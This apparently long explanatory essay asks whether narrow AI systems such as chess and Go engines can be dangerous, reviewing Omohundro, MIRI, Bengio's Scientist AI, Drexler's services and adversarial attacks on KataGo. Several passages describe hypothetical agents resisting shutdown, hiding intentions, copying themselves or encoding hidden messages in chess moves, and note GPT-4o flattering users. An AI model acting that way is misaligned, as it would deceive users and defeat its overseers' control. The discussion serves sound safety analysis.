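Omohundro (2009) warned in *The Basic AI Drives* that a chess-playing robot would act outside the game unless it was designed very carefully. It would resist being turned off, steal resources, and break into other machines to copy itself. A robot that is switched off can't play chess, so almost any way of staying on would serve its goal.

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a reply on the website of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, calls this "impossible by definition". A chess program searches only the space its programmers define, and its goal has no meaning outside that space, however much computing power it has. If they widened the space to include events in the world, harmful strategies would be no surprise. Someone who teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people should expect that it might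 kill its opponent.

The two sides disagree mostly because they have different machines in mind. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that acts in the world to achieve its goal, and he assumed that it could model the future effects of its actions. Although its only goal is chess, his robot is a general agent, unlike Stockfish.

More recently, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has used a real chess engine, Stockfish, as an example of goal-oriented behaviour. MIRI's *The Problem* describes how Stockfish always plays to win and immediately finds a new plan when its opponent blocks the old one. MIRI expects any AI that can carry out long, complicated tasks in the real world to be just as persistent, and to treat people who want to shut it down as obstacles.

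The online post *Chess bots do not have goals* disputes this description. A chess bot doesn't seek out more games, bait weaker players into mistakes or react when its opponent makes an illegal move. Many goals would lead to the same choices among legal moves, and only a few of them would also look like "trying to win" in the real world. Training rewards only the moves, so it can't favour those few. Any part of the network that dealt with the world outside the board would waste compute.

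In the comments, the post's author guessed that Yudkowsky and many others believe "even a chess bot should become dangerous" with enough optimisation. A MIRI employee who had worked on *The Problem* replied that they had "never heard anyone express this belief". The employee suspected that someone could arrive at it only by stretching "chess bot" to cover something like ChatGPT, which can play chess but was trained very differently. One employee can't speak for everybody, and Omohundro's talk comes fairly close to that belief. But *The Problem* itself says that having a goal can't be sufficient for superintelligence, or Stockfish would qualify.

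The employee had a different explanation of why chess systems are safe. They do pursue goals, but they have a very small action space, so someone could generate every possible output in advance and check whether any was likely to kill people. A chess move takes a piece from one square to another, so there are at most 64 × 63 = 4,032 moves to check, plus a few extra options when a pawn reaches the far side. A chatbot that chooses from 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^470 different 100-token messages, which is too many for anyone to check.

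The post's author preferred to focus on how narrow the training is. The author thought a language model could learn to play good chess without acquiring any desire to win, because nothing in the training would reward such a desire. Another commenter compared what the two kinds of system can represent. The Go program AlphaGo models the board and the opponent's possible moves but learns almost nothing about the opponent as a person. Language models train on text about nearly everything, and as an example of the result, the commenter said GPT-4o had learned to win users' approval by flattering them.

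It is more useful to ask what a system's outputs can cause than how many it can produce. A system with only two outputs would be very dangerous if one of them launched a missile. A theorem prover can produce an unlimited number of proofs, yet it can do little harm if they go only to a program that checks them. The MIRI employee guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers are basically safe, but said it depends a lot on how they work.

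Even chess moves could carry a message. A player who chooses among 30 legal moves can convey nearly five bits with each choice, so 40 moves could spell out about 24 characters of ordinary computer text. To send such a message, an engine would need to know that there was a reader and what to tell them, and no amount of chess practice would teach it either. So Stockfish's small action space makes it safe partly because its training was also narrow.

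Yudkowsky doesn't expect restricted outputs to contain a more general system. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he claims that a sufficiently powerful mind could gain overwhelming capabilities through "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". Text that people read would probably be enough. This is an assertion about minds that nobody has built, but it means that the safety of chess engines offers little reassurance about general AI.

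### Red cars and blue cars

Some tasks sound much narrower than they are. Yudkowsky and Soares recall senior figures in AI suggesting that a powerful AI could persuade politicians around the world to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only need to talk, and would have no robots or biology laboratory.

In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that persuasion at this level requires general ability. A political leader who knew the AI could talk anyone into anything would be on guard. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict how the leader might react to different statements and find a sequence of them that leads to an unlikely result. They think the AI would need to be capable of at least the thoughts humans can have.

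They add that developers couldn't limit this ability to predicting people, because they train AI systems instead of designing their inner workings. In their comparison, a system that learns to drive red cars very well can also drive blue cars. Yudkowsky had already used this comparison in *AGI Ruin*. He claimed that the algorithms training finds most easily for problems people want solved also work on problems people want left unsolved.

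The comparison makes the conclusion look more certain than it is. Driving skill carries over between cars of different colours because colour has nothing to do with driving. But learning to drive doesn't teach anyone to fly a plane, and the chess engine Stockfish can't play draughts. How far skill at persuasion carries over to hacking, for example, depends on how much the two tasks have in common. Having an ability also doesn't mean using it against people, so Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate argument that the AI's goals would give it a reason to do so.

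People have been wrong before about which tasks need general intelligence. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* quotes Bostrom, who wrote that one might have expected playing great chess to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking, but it didn't. Someone might similarly find a way for narrow AI to persuade people.

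Chess suits narrow methods unusually well, though. The rules are fixed, every game has a clear result and a program can play against itself millions of times. A conversation can depend on anything the listener knows or cares about, and no program can practise on millions of heads of state. Narrow methods may be good enough for choosing the most effective of a hundred advertisements. The argument for general ability is much stronger when the AI has to persuade a wary leader whose objections it has never met before.

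Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that narrow systems rarely change the world. They consider an AI that only produces mathematical proofs for a trusted program to check, and ask which theorem would stop the next developer from building a dangerous AI. "I am safe to use" isn't a mathematical statement, and anyone who could turn it into one would understand intelligence so well that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof. They think people who make such proposals imagine a tightly restricted AI when discussing its safety but an almost unrestricted one when discussing its benefits.

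Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Deep Blue, whose victory caused no great economic change, with ChatGPT, which made people expect one, but this compares only two systems. They also set a very high standard for a narrow tool, which is that it must stop anybody from building superintelligence. A tool could transform medicine and still not meet that standard. They say only that they have found no narrow plan that works, and they suspect that this is not a coincidence.

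The argument also doesn't carry over easily from benefits to harm. Causing one disaster might be much easier than preventing every dangerous AI project in the world, which means dealing with many opponents who can all adapt. So even if no narrow system could save the world, one might still seriously damage it.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on intuition when they say that persuading people takes a detailed model of people. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved something similar for some kinds of agent. They asked whether an agent could learn to achieve many different goals without learning how its environment works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can keep reacting to the world itself.

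*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous. Researchers apply it to anything from video generators to simulators. Richens and colleagues use it for a set of estimates of how likely each possible next state is, given each state of the environment and each available action.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state, the probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from any other. The agent receives a goal and picks its actions without randomness.

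A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of the goal, n, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 90% of the best possible agent's.

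Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must pull the lever 100 times and can aim for the door to open either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent chooses "more than 50" when k is 50 and "at most 90" when k is 90. As the experimenter raises k, the agent switches goals at about 70, which reveals that the probability is about 70%. A less reliable agent might switch too early or too late, and a longer series of pulls gives a more precise estimate.

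For an event with a probability of 0.5, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth of goals | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best possible | Agent at least 10% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent that meets this standard for very long goals must have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it usually fails. Success at n suitably chosen goals is enough for the proof, so the agent doesn't have to succeed at every conceivable goal.

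Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents they trained in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions, extending it to environments that the agent can see only in part and to agents that choose partly at random. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate must be below one half and the estimates are less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that even agents that can achieve only a simpler class of goals contain a world model.

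These results support the flexibility view because they suggest that a system couldn't reliably carry out many long plans in human society without learning a lot about how that society works. They don't count against the importance of compute, since the system might learn this through scale. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world.

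In this theorem, a "general" agent is one that can pursue many goals within a single environment, which could be a chessboard. A program that could reach any requested position would have to contain a model of chess, but it would not need a model of the room around it. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, because it also requires knowing what causes what.

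The theorem covers shutdown poorly. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as permanent shutdown. An agent can also meet the theorem's conditions and know little about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, an agent at least 90% as successful as the best possible on goals of depth 1,001 could have an error of up to 0.0015 in its estimate of that probability, which is larger than the probability itself. A system that people hardly ever try to interfere with could therefore be very competent at its usual work and have no idea how they would interfere.

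The proof also depends on comparing the agent's choices across several goals. A system that pursues only one goal might succeed with fixed routines that happen to work, as a plant does. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

Short-sighted agents need no world model. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues consider an agent whose goals concern only the state immediately after its next action. Even if the agent performs perfectly, nobody can estimate the probabilities from its choices, even roughly. Such an agent might still have learned a world model, but it could perform just as well without one. The Facebook news feed, as Christiano describes it, is close to this kind of system because it selects posts for their immediate effects. The theorem puts no limit on the harm a short-sighted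 system could do through side effects, especially if millions of people use it every day.

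## Two other answers: narrow skill is enough, or several properties must combine

If a short-sighted news feed can do harm through its side effects, an AI system can be dangerous without being flexible. Some people go further and think a single superhuman skill in the wrong field is enough. Others doubt that any single property, whether compute, flexibility or skill, is enough, and look for the combination that makes a system dangerous.

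### One dangerous skill

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an essay in the AI publication Transformer, addresses people who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming soon. It defines AGI as a future system that could do almost everything humans can. AI progress has been uneven so far, with superhuman results in some areas and poor ones in others. If this continues, the essay predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

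The essay's main example is an expert who wants to create a new biological weapon. The expert needs a model that is very good at biology, and the model's other abilities don't matter. The essay makes the same point about large cyber attacks and about helping an amateur build a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. It compares such systems to a toddler with a gun, who understands very little but can still kill somebody.

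The weapon examples are all cases of misuse. The essay accepts that loss of control, unlike these risks, depends on AGI. Its argument still matters because switching off the program wouldn't help the victims of an epidemic that had already started.

Some of the essay's other examples aren't narrow AI. One is GPT-4o, a general-purpose model whose extreme flattery may have played a part in several suicides. A general-purpose model with one outstanding skill differs from a system that has only that skill, because it could also explain a laboratory procedure to a beginner and suggest what to do when the procedure goes wrong. A program that only predicts protein shapes is of little use to non-experts.

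Transformer doesn't explain why loss of control requires AGI. If AGI means being able to do almost everything, the requirement seems too strict, because a system might defeat attempts to stop it and still be bad at many things people do.

### Winning with blind spots

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, an online post, uses chess to argue that an AI with obvious weaknesses could still defeat humanity. It gives Stockfish's rating as 3700 and the human record as 2882. By the Elo formula, a player 818 points behind should score a little under one point in 100 games, probably from two draws.

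Yet Stockfish misjudges some positions that a beginner can understand. In a "fortress", the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the stronger side can't break through. In the post's example, White has extra pieces but can't use them to make progress, and Black can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Stockfish rates the position as clearly winning for White. It relies heavily on looking ahead, and it corrects this rating only when its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

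Commenters replied that fortresses are rare and that Stockfish's developers have had little reason to deal with them. Every change to the program must pass a series of test games, and code that detects fortresses hasn't added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. One commenter thought it would be easy to make a slightly weaker engine without this flaw. The post's author suspected a deeper problem, that Stockfish evaluates a position piece by piece while people can see it as a whole.

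The author concludes that an AI could take over the world without being better than people at everything, and gives the example of an AI that dominates humans at everything except ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's visual puzzles that AI systems found very hard at the time. But such an AI would be extremely general, so the example suggests that an AI doesn't need to be perfectly flexible to be dangerous, which is a much weaker claim than that one skill is enough.

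Chess is also an unusually bad game for the weaker side. Every game starts from the same position, so a player who wants a fortress has to build it while the engine attacks. People who want to stop an AI can prepare in advance and choose where to resist. They can cut off its electricity, stop paying for its computers or change the law, and no legal chess move is equivalent to any of these. They can also search for the AI's blind spots and share what they find, as researchers have done with Go engines. A draw might be good enough for them, if it means the AI gets no further and they can still switch it off.

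However, an AI that acts in the world doesn't have to follow the rules of chess either. It could copy itself or pay people to help it, and people might not notice the conflict until late. The outcome depends on whether people can find and exploit its weaknesses in time. An AI that is bad at visual puzzles could probably still win, but one that can't cope with an unfamiliar kind of resistance probably couldn't, and a narrow system is likely to have that weakness.

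### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests reading "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence". Autonomy is how much a system does without human input or oversight. Generality is how broad its abilities are and how well it adapts. Intelligence is how competent it is at cognitive tasks. He expects the most acute risks from systems that are high in all three.

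His examples include systems with one or two of the properties. This table simplifies them to "high" and "low":

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High | High | Low |
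| Capable general system that only answers questions | Low | High | High |

Aguirre's reasoning is partly about predictability. A top chess program may play an unexpected move, but it will only play chess. A general system can surprise its developers with the *kinds* of things it does. If it only answers questions, people can check a surprising answer before acting on it. If it is autonomous but not very capable, people can probably correct it. A system with all three properties could do something new without asking, and outperform the people trying to stop it. Aguirre adds that only humans have had this combination so far, and that an AI with it could replace people entirely instead of just helping them with particular tasks.

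He thinks a system can be unsafe even if it lacks one of the properties. He compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger: both can injure their owner, but only the tiger is dangerous by nature. He would also put an expert virology system under stricter rules, even if it were narrow and passive. So he agrees with Transformer that narrow skill can be enough for misuse, and he uses the combination mainly to explain how people could lose control.

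Compute isn't on Aguirre's list of three properties, and its importance varies among them. He notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, so outstanding skill in a narrow field can take fairly little compute. For agency, meaning the ability to pursue goals through planned action, he gave only a 5% chance that AI would reach human level by scaling current techniques. He gave a 90% chance that it would get there by combining them with other known techniques, such as software that lets a language model take actions.

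Aguirre also warns that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others. A self-driving car, for example, needs extensive knowledge of the world before it is reliable enough for the road, even though driving seems like a narrow task. Reliability in turn makes autonomy possible. Aguirre points out that a system with 97% accuracy per step will complete a 20-step task only about half the time. By the same arithmetic, it would complete a 100-step task about one time in 20, so someone has to watch it. At 99.9% per step, it would complete the 100-step task nine times out of ten, so its owner might stop watching it.

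### Services that keep to their tasks

Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed a way for AI to become superhuman at nearly everything without any system having all three properties. Developers would build many AI services, each for a limited task. On this view, broad knowledge isn't dangerous in itself. A translation system, his example of a safe service, might know a huge amount about the world, because this improves its translations, and still do nothing but translate.

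One of the services would be developing new services. If no existing service could handle a task, AI tools would help build one that could. The whole collection could then handle almost any task, even if each service were narrow. This isn't quite cognitive flexibility as defined here, because a new service might need a lot of training for its task. But if developing it were quick and cheap enough, a customer might not notice the difference.

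Richard Ngo discussed the proposal with Drexler and summarised it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Each service would use limited resources and focus on its current job, without planning for the distant future. A group of services might not behave like a single agent, since its members could compete or criticise each other's work. Few people would want a unified agent if services could do the same jobs equally well.

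Drexler warns in his report that services could still empower bad actors, produce addictive applications and help someone build a dangerous agent. He also calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging.

Ngo agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn to imitate lawyers from court documents without understanding law as they do. But he doubted that services could do everything. Less powerful services are easier to make safe, but they are also harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

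His main reason was that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to hold an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he kept revising it. He couldn't see how to divide that understanding between an essay-writing service and an AI-safety service. The chief executive's job, which he later used as an example of work with too little training data, has the same problem. Separate services for hiring, strategy and speeches would each need to understand the whole company.

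Ngo also noted that people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient for one system to provide them all, especially if it could learn new tasks quickly. General-purpose language models have since developed in roughly this way, which counts against the idea that each service needs its own specialised system. It doesn't show that broad ability brings long-term goals, since a model that can do many things may still do only what a user asks.

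### Agency as the dangerous ingredient

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also name three properties but divide them differently. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *Intelligence* covers both knowledge and reasoning, so a narrow system has limited intelligence in this sense. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program that only estimates the probability that a photograph shows a cat has no preference about the answer.

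Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs all three properties to cause the loss of control they fear. Like Omohundro, they think that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. If it is intelligent enough, it may realise that people could switch it off, and so hide its intentions from them. With enough affordances, it could copy itself to other computers or pay people to work for it. A chess engine has a goal, but it doesn't have enough intelligence or affordances to be dangerous.

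Compute makes this worse in two ways, according to Bengio and colleagues. An agent needs certain abilities to escape human control, such as hacking and deception, and more compute makes it more likely to have them. More compute also increases the damage it could do afterwards, for example by designing biological weapons. If more compute doubled both the chance of a disaster and the number of expected victims, the expected harm would be four times as great. (These figures are only an illustration, as their argument doesn't put numbers on the effect.)

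They also worry about agents that pursue an imperfect measure of what people want. Teaching usually improves both pupils' understanding and their test scores, but a school that cares only about scores may eventually raise them at the expense of understanding. A more powerful agent can push its measure further, so it is more likely to reach the point where raising the measure no longer gives people what they want. More compute makes this danger worse, but the danger comes from having a goal, and a system without goals would not pose it.

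They therefore propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that might explain the evidence, and another uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If two theories fit the evidence equally well and only one predicts that a new chemical will be poisonous, the system should report a 50% chance of poisoning rather than choose one theory. It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent, by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high.

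For each question, the theories and evidence determine a single correct probability, and Bengio and colleagues expect more compute to bring the system closer to it. If they are right, extra compute would make a Scientist AI safer, though it would make an agent more dangerous. But the Scientist AI gives more weight to simpler theories, as does the idealised predictor in Christiano's argument. Christiano feared that simple theories might contain manipulative beings, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect a preference for simplicity to favour honest theories without hidden agendas. No one has tested either view at the scale that matters.

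In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain in more detail how training could avoid creating goals. They would label most training text as something a person said, so that the system learns to explain people's statements instead of adopting their aims. If an engineer writes that a bridge is safe, the data would record who wrote it and when, but leave open whether the bridge is safe. Training would also never reward the system for what happens after someone uses its predictions, whereas Christiano's scaled-up A/B test keeps whatever changes have the desired effect on the world.

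They prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a serious disaster would require the predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose a disaster required one particular pattern of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. Someone answering at random would produce that pattern about once in 10^30 attempts. Training could still make the pattern more likely by accident, so the proof has to assume a limit on that increase.

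The proof doesn't cover misuse or mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute. Bengio and colleagues also state what the data labelling must achieve but don't give a finished method. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger safety system, which would also need independent checks and controls on what AI agents can do.

### Putting the missing property back

A common objection to all these proposals is that each relies on a system lacking something that would make it dangerous, and users may have good reasons to add it. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this to a Scientist AI by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. The Scientist AI might still have no goal of its own, but it and the loop together would behave like an agent. Bengio and colleagues hope to prevent this with guardrails,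 security measures and laws.

Businesses have an ordinary reason to build such loops, because waiting for a person is slow. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo imagines a chief executive who can't improve on the advice of one AI or on the way another carries it out. The company no longer needs the chief executive, so it connects the two systems and perhaps tells them to "maximise shareholder value". Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

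Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think general ability may first appear in a group of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They call this "patchwork AGI". Suppose someone wants a financial report. One agent plans the work and has a second find company filings and market news. A third extracts revenue and profit figures, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first puts the report together. Specialised agents are often cheaper than one that can do everything, and shared communication standards make them easier to connect.

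Tomašev and colleagues worry that such a group could become generally capable without anyone noticing. Skills could accumulate slowly, or a better coordinating agent could suddenly make existing skills far more useful. *Position* (2026) goes further and presents systems of connected agents as a foreseeable path to AGI, in contrast to scaling up a single model. If that is right, the compute used to train any one model may be a poor guide to what the whole group can do.

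Connecting narrow systems doesn't remove the need for flexibility, though. Linking a chess engine, a route planner and a protein model wouldn't by itself create a general agent. Something has to understand an unfamiliar request, decide which system can help and notice when the result is wrong. In the financial example, the first agent does this. Ngo similarly expected that a service overseeing the others would need a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork might manage without a central coordinator if agents could find and hire one another, but those agents would still have to judge what help they needed.

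People could coordinate the systems themselves. Aguirre wants developers to combine limited AI systems, with humans overseeing how the parts work together. The combination could be very capable and very general, but it wouldn't act independently. So the same tools could be fairly safe or very dangerous depending on who directs them, and Ngo's example of a chief executive shows why a company might be tempted to let an AI direct them.

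Tests of the individual tools might not reveal the change. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) models mathematically how groups of agents divide up work. In the model, better communication or a better way of assigning tasks can tip a group into coordinated behaviour even though no agent has improved. The quality of the agents still limits what the group can do. Crude agents can support a simple coder-reviewer partnership but not a whole organisation.

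## Does more computing power take a narrow system outside its domain?

DeepMind trained the Go program AlphaGo Zero with roughly as many operations as OpenAI used for the language model GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero only plays Go, while GPT-3 handles many kinds of task.

### Go and text for the same compute

The estimates behind this comparison disagree about AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, listed it as one of the first two systems above 10^23 operations in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024). An OpenAI analysis, *AI and compute* (2018), found that AlphaGo Zero used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, so AlphaGo Zero would have taken about 1.4 × 10^23. But Epoch AI's newer table gives AlphaGo Zero only 6.5 × 10^20, nearly 500 times less than the 3.1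 × 10^23 that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-3.

The newer figure probably leaves out the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to produce its training data. This is an inference, because *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its methods, doesn't explain how Epoch AI treats self-play. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, describe a run of 4.9 million such games, with 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation needs roughly one evaluation by the network. By a rule of thumb in *Estimation*, learning from a position takes about as much compute as three evaluations. If AlphaGo Zero learned from each position about once, it used over 500 times as much compute for playing as for learning. Adding the games would raise the newer figure to about 3.5 × 10^23, close to GPT-3's.

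AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, gives a second comparison. Epoch AI's newer table puts its training compute at 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's. alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, calculated 2 × 10^23, which a commenter later corrected to 6 × 10^22 because the calculation had confused chips with the boards that hold them. Even the lowest figure is about a fifth of GPT-3's, yet AlphaStar plays only StarCraft II.

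A developer can use about as much compute as GPT-3 took and still end up with a specialist, as AlphaGo Zero shows. It was trained only on Go positions and rewarded only for winning, whereas GPT-3 learned to predict text on almost every subject people write about.

Comparing one pair of systems can't establish which of their differences matters, because their networks also had different designs. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3, on ten million chess games that Stockfish had annotated. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans, but it could only play chess. The design of GPT-3's network therefore can't explain its breadth without the varied text in its training data.

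The comparison also stops at a fairly low level of compute. Rahman and colleagues found no game-playing systems above 10^23 operations after 2017, while language models kept growing. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at 5 × 10^26 operations, about 1,600 times GPT-3's figure. No developer has announced a board-game program on that scale, so we can only infer from how such programs learn that one would still only play its game.

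### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, has a network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the game's result. A search uses these to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its predictions closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

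For each position, training tries to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a)

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the network's prediction. For each move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave it, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to it. If the network predicted 0.2 and then won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. With a prediction of 0.9, it would have been 0.01. The second term is the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, with the search's shares as the target instead of the next word. The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters, but no term for anything outside the game.

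*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how DeepMind applied this method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, supplying only the rules of each. The learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network can't play shogi, however good it gets at chess. Somebody has to provide the rules of shogi and train a new network, starting from random moves.

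The method also needs a huge amount of practice. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after a couple of days and about five million games, and that it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. AlphaGo Zero is outstanding at Go, but needing millions of practice games to learn each new game is almost the opposite of cognitive flexibility.

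More computing power lets a program play more practice games, but the program still needs an environment to practise in. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn pointed out that programs like AlphaZero had all succeeded in settings that a computer could simulate perfectly. Simulations for robot arms left out details of how surfaces feel, so a robot still needed real experience to learn to screw on a bottle cap. DeepMind's later program MuZero partly removed this limit by learning to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules. It still had to practise in the game itself, which its developers chose.

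### Beating a superhuman Go program

A system with plenty of compute can have serious gaps even inside its own domain. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent much as AlphaZero was trained, except that it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only to beat that copy.

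Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, when the computer scoring rules made KataGo the loser. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo wasn't using search, and was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. After the researchers gave KataGo a simple rule against ending games early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against the protected version and found a more interesting weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before the capture. This adversary took 14% as much training compute as KataGo. It also worked against the original KataGo, and extra search helped KataGo only partly:

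| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. Searching about 2,400 times as many positions raised its win rate against the adversary from roughly 3% to 28%, though the last row covers only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 42%. A search of that size takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

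The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved networks, it won 47% of games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% against one that searched 100,000. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three broader defences: more practice on positions constructed by hand, repeated rounds of attack and defence,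 and a different network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none reliably stopped newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

KataGo's practice games evidently contained too few of these rings for it to learn how to judge them. If so much self-play leaves gaps in Go, there is little reason to expect it to make a system competent at anything else. But the experiments give less reason to think that people could easily defeat a dangerous AI. Wang and colleagues could test KataGo's network on any position and lose as many practice games as they liked. People facing a dangerous system might get only one attempt, and the system might learn from it too.

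### Playing without a queen

Wang and colleagues won through a blind spot, but a player can also beat a stronger opponent by starting with more pieces, as in an odds game of chess. An amateur with an estimated rating of about 1100 tried this against Stockfish 14, whose estimated rating was 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives the amateur about one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, the amateur won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Giving Stockfish more time to search didn't change this.

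Other handicaps made less difference. The amateur won about half the games in which Stockfish lacked both bishops. When it lacked a rook, the amateur lost about 20 games before getting a draw and played about 30 more before winning one. By the usual count, a rook is worth 5 points and two bishops are worth 6, so the handicaps are almost equal. But the extra rook helped the amateur much less early in the game, because a rook starts in the corner and does little until later, and by then Stockfish had usually won back the difference.

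These were informal games by one player, and Stockfish wasn't designed for them. It assumes that its opponent will reply well, so it doesn't look for moves that would confuse a beginner. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, another engine, have since trained a network to play humans without its queen, and it beats many strong amateurs in fast games. The size of the handicap people need therefore depends partly on what the engine was trained for.

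Being vastly better at chess didn't make Stockfish unbeatable from a bad enough position. Critics of this comparison reply that the real world offers many more options than chess, including secrecy and persuasion, so intelligence should count for more there. They may be right, but only a system that can use those options would benefit, and Stockfish can only choose chess moves.

### General models at the chessboard

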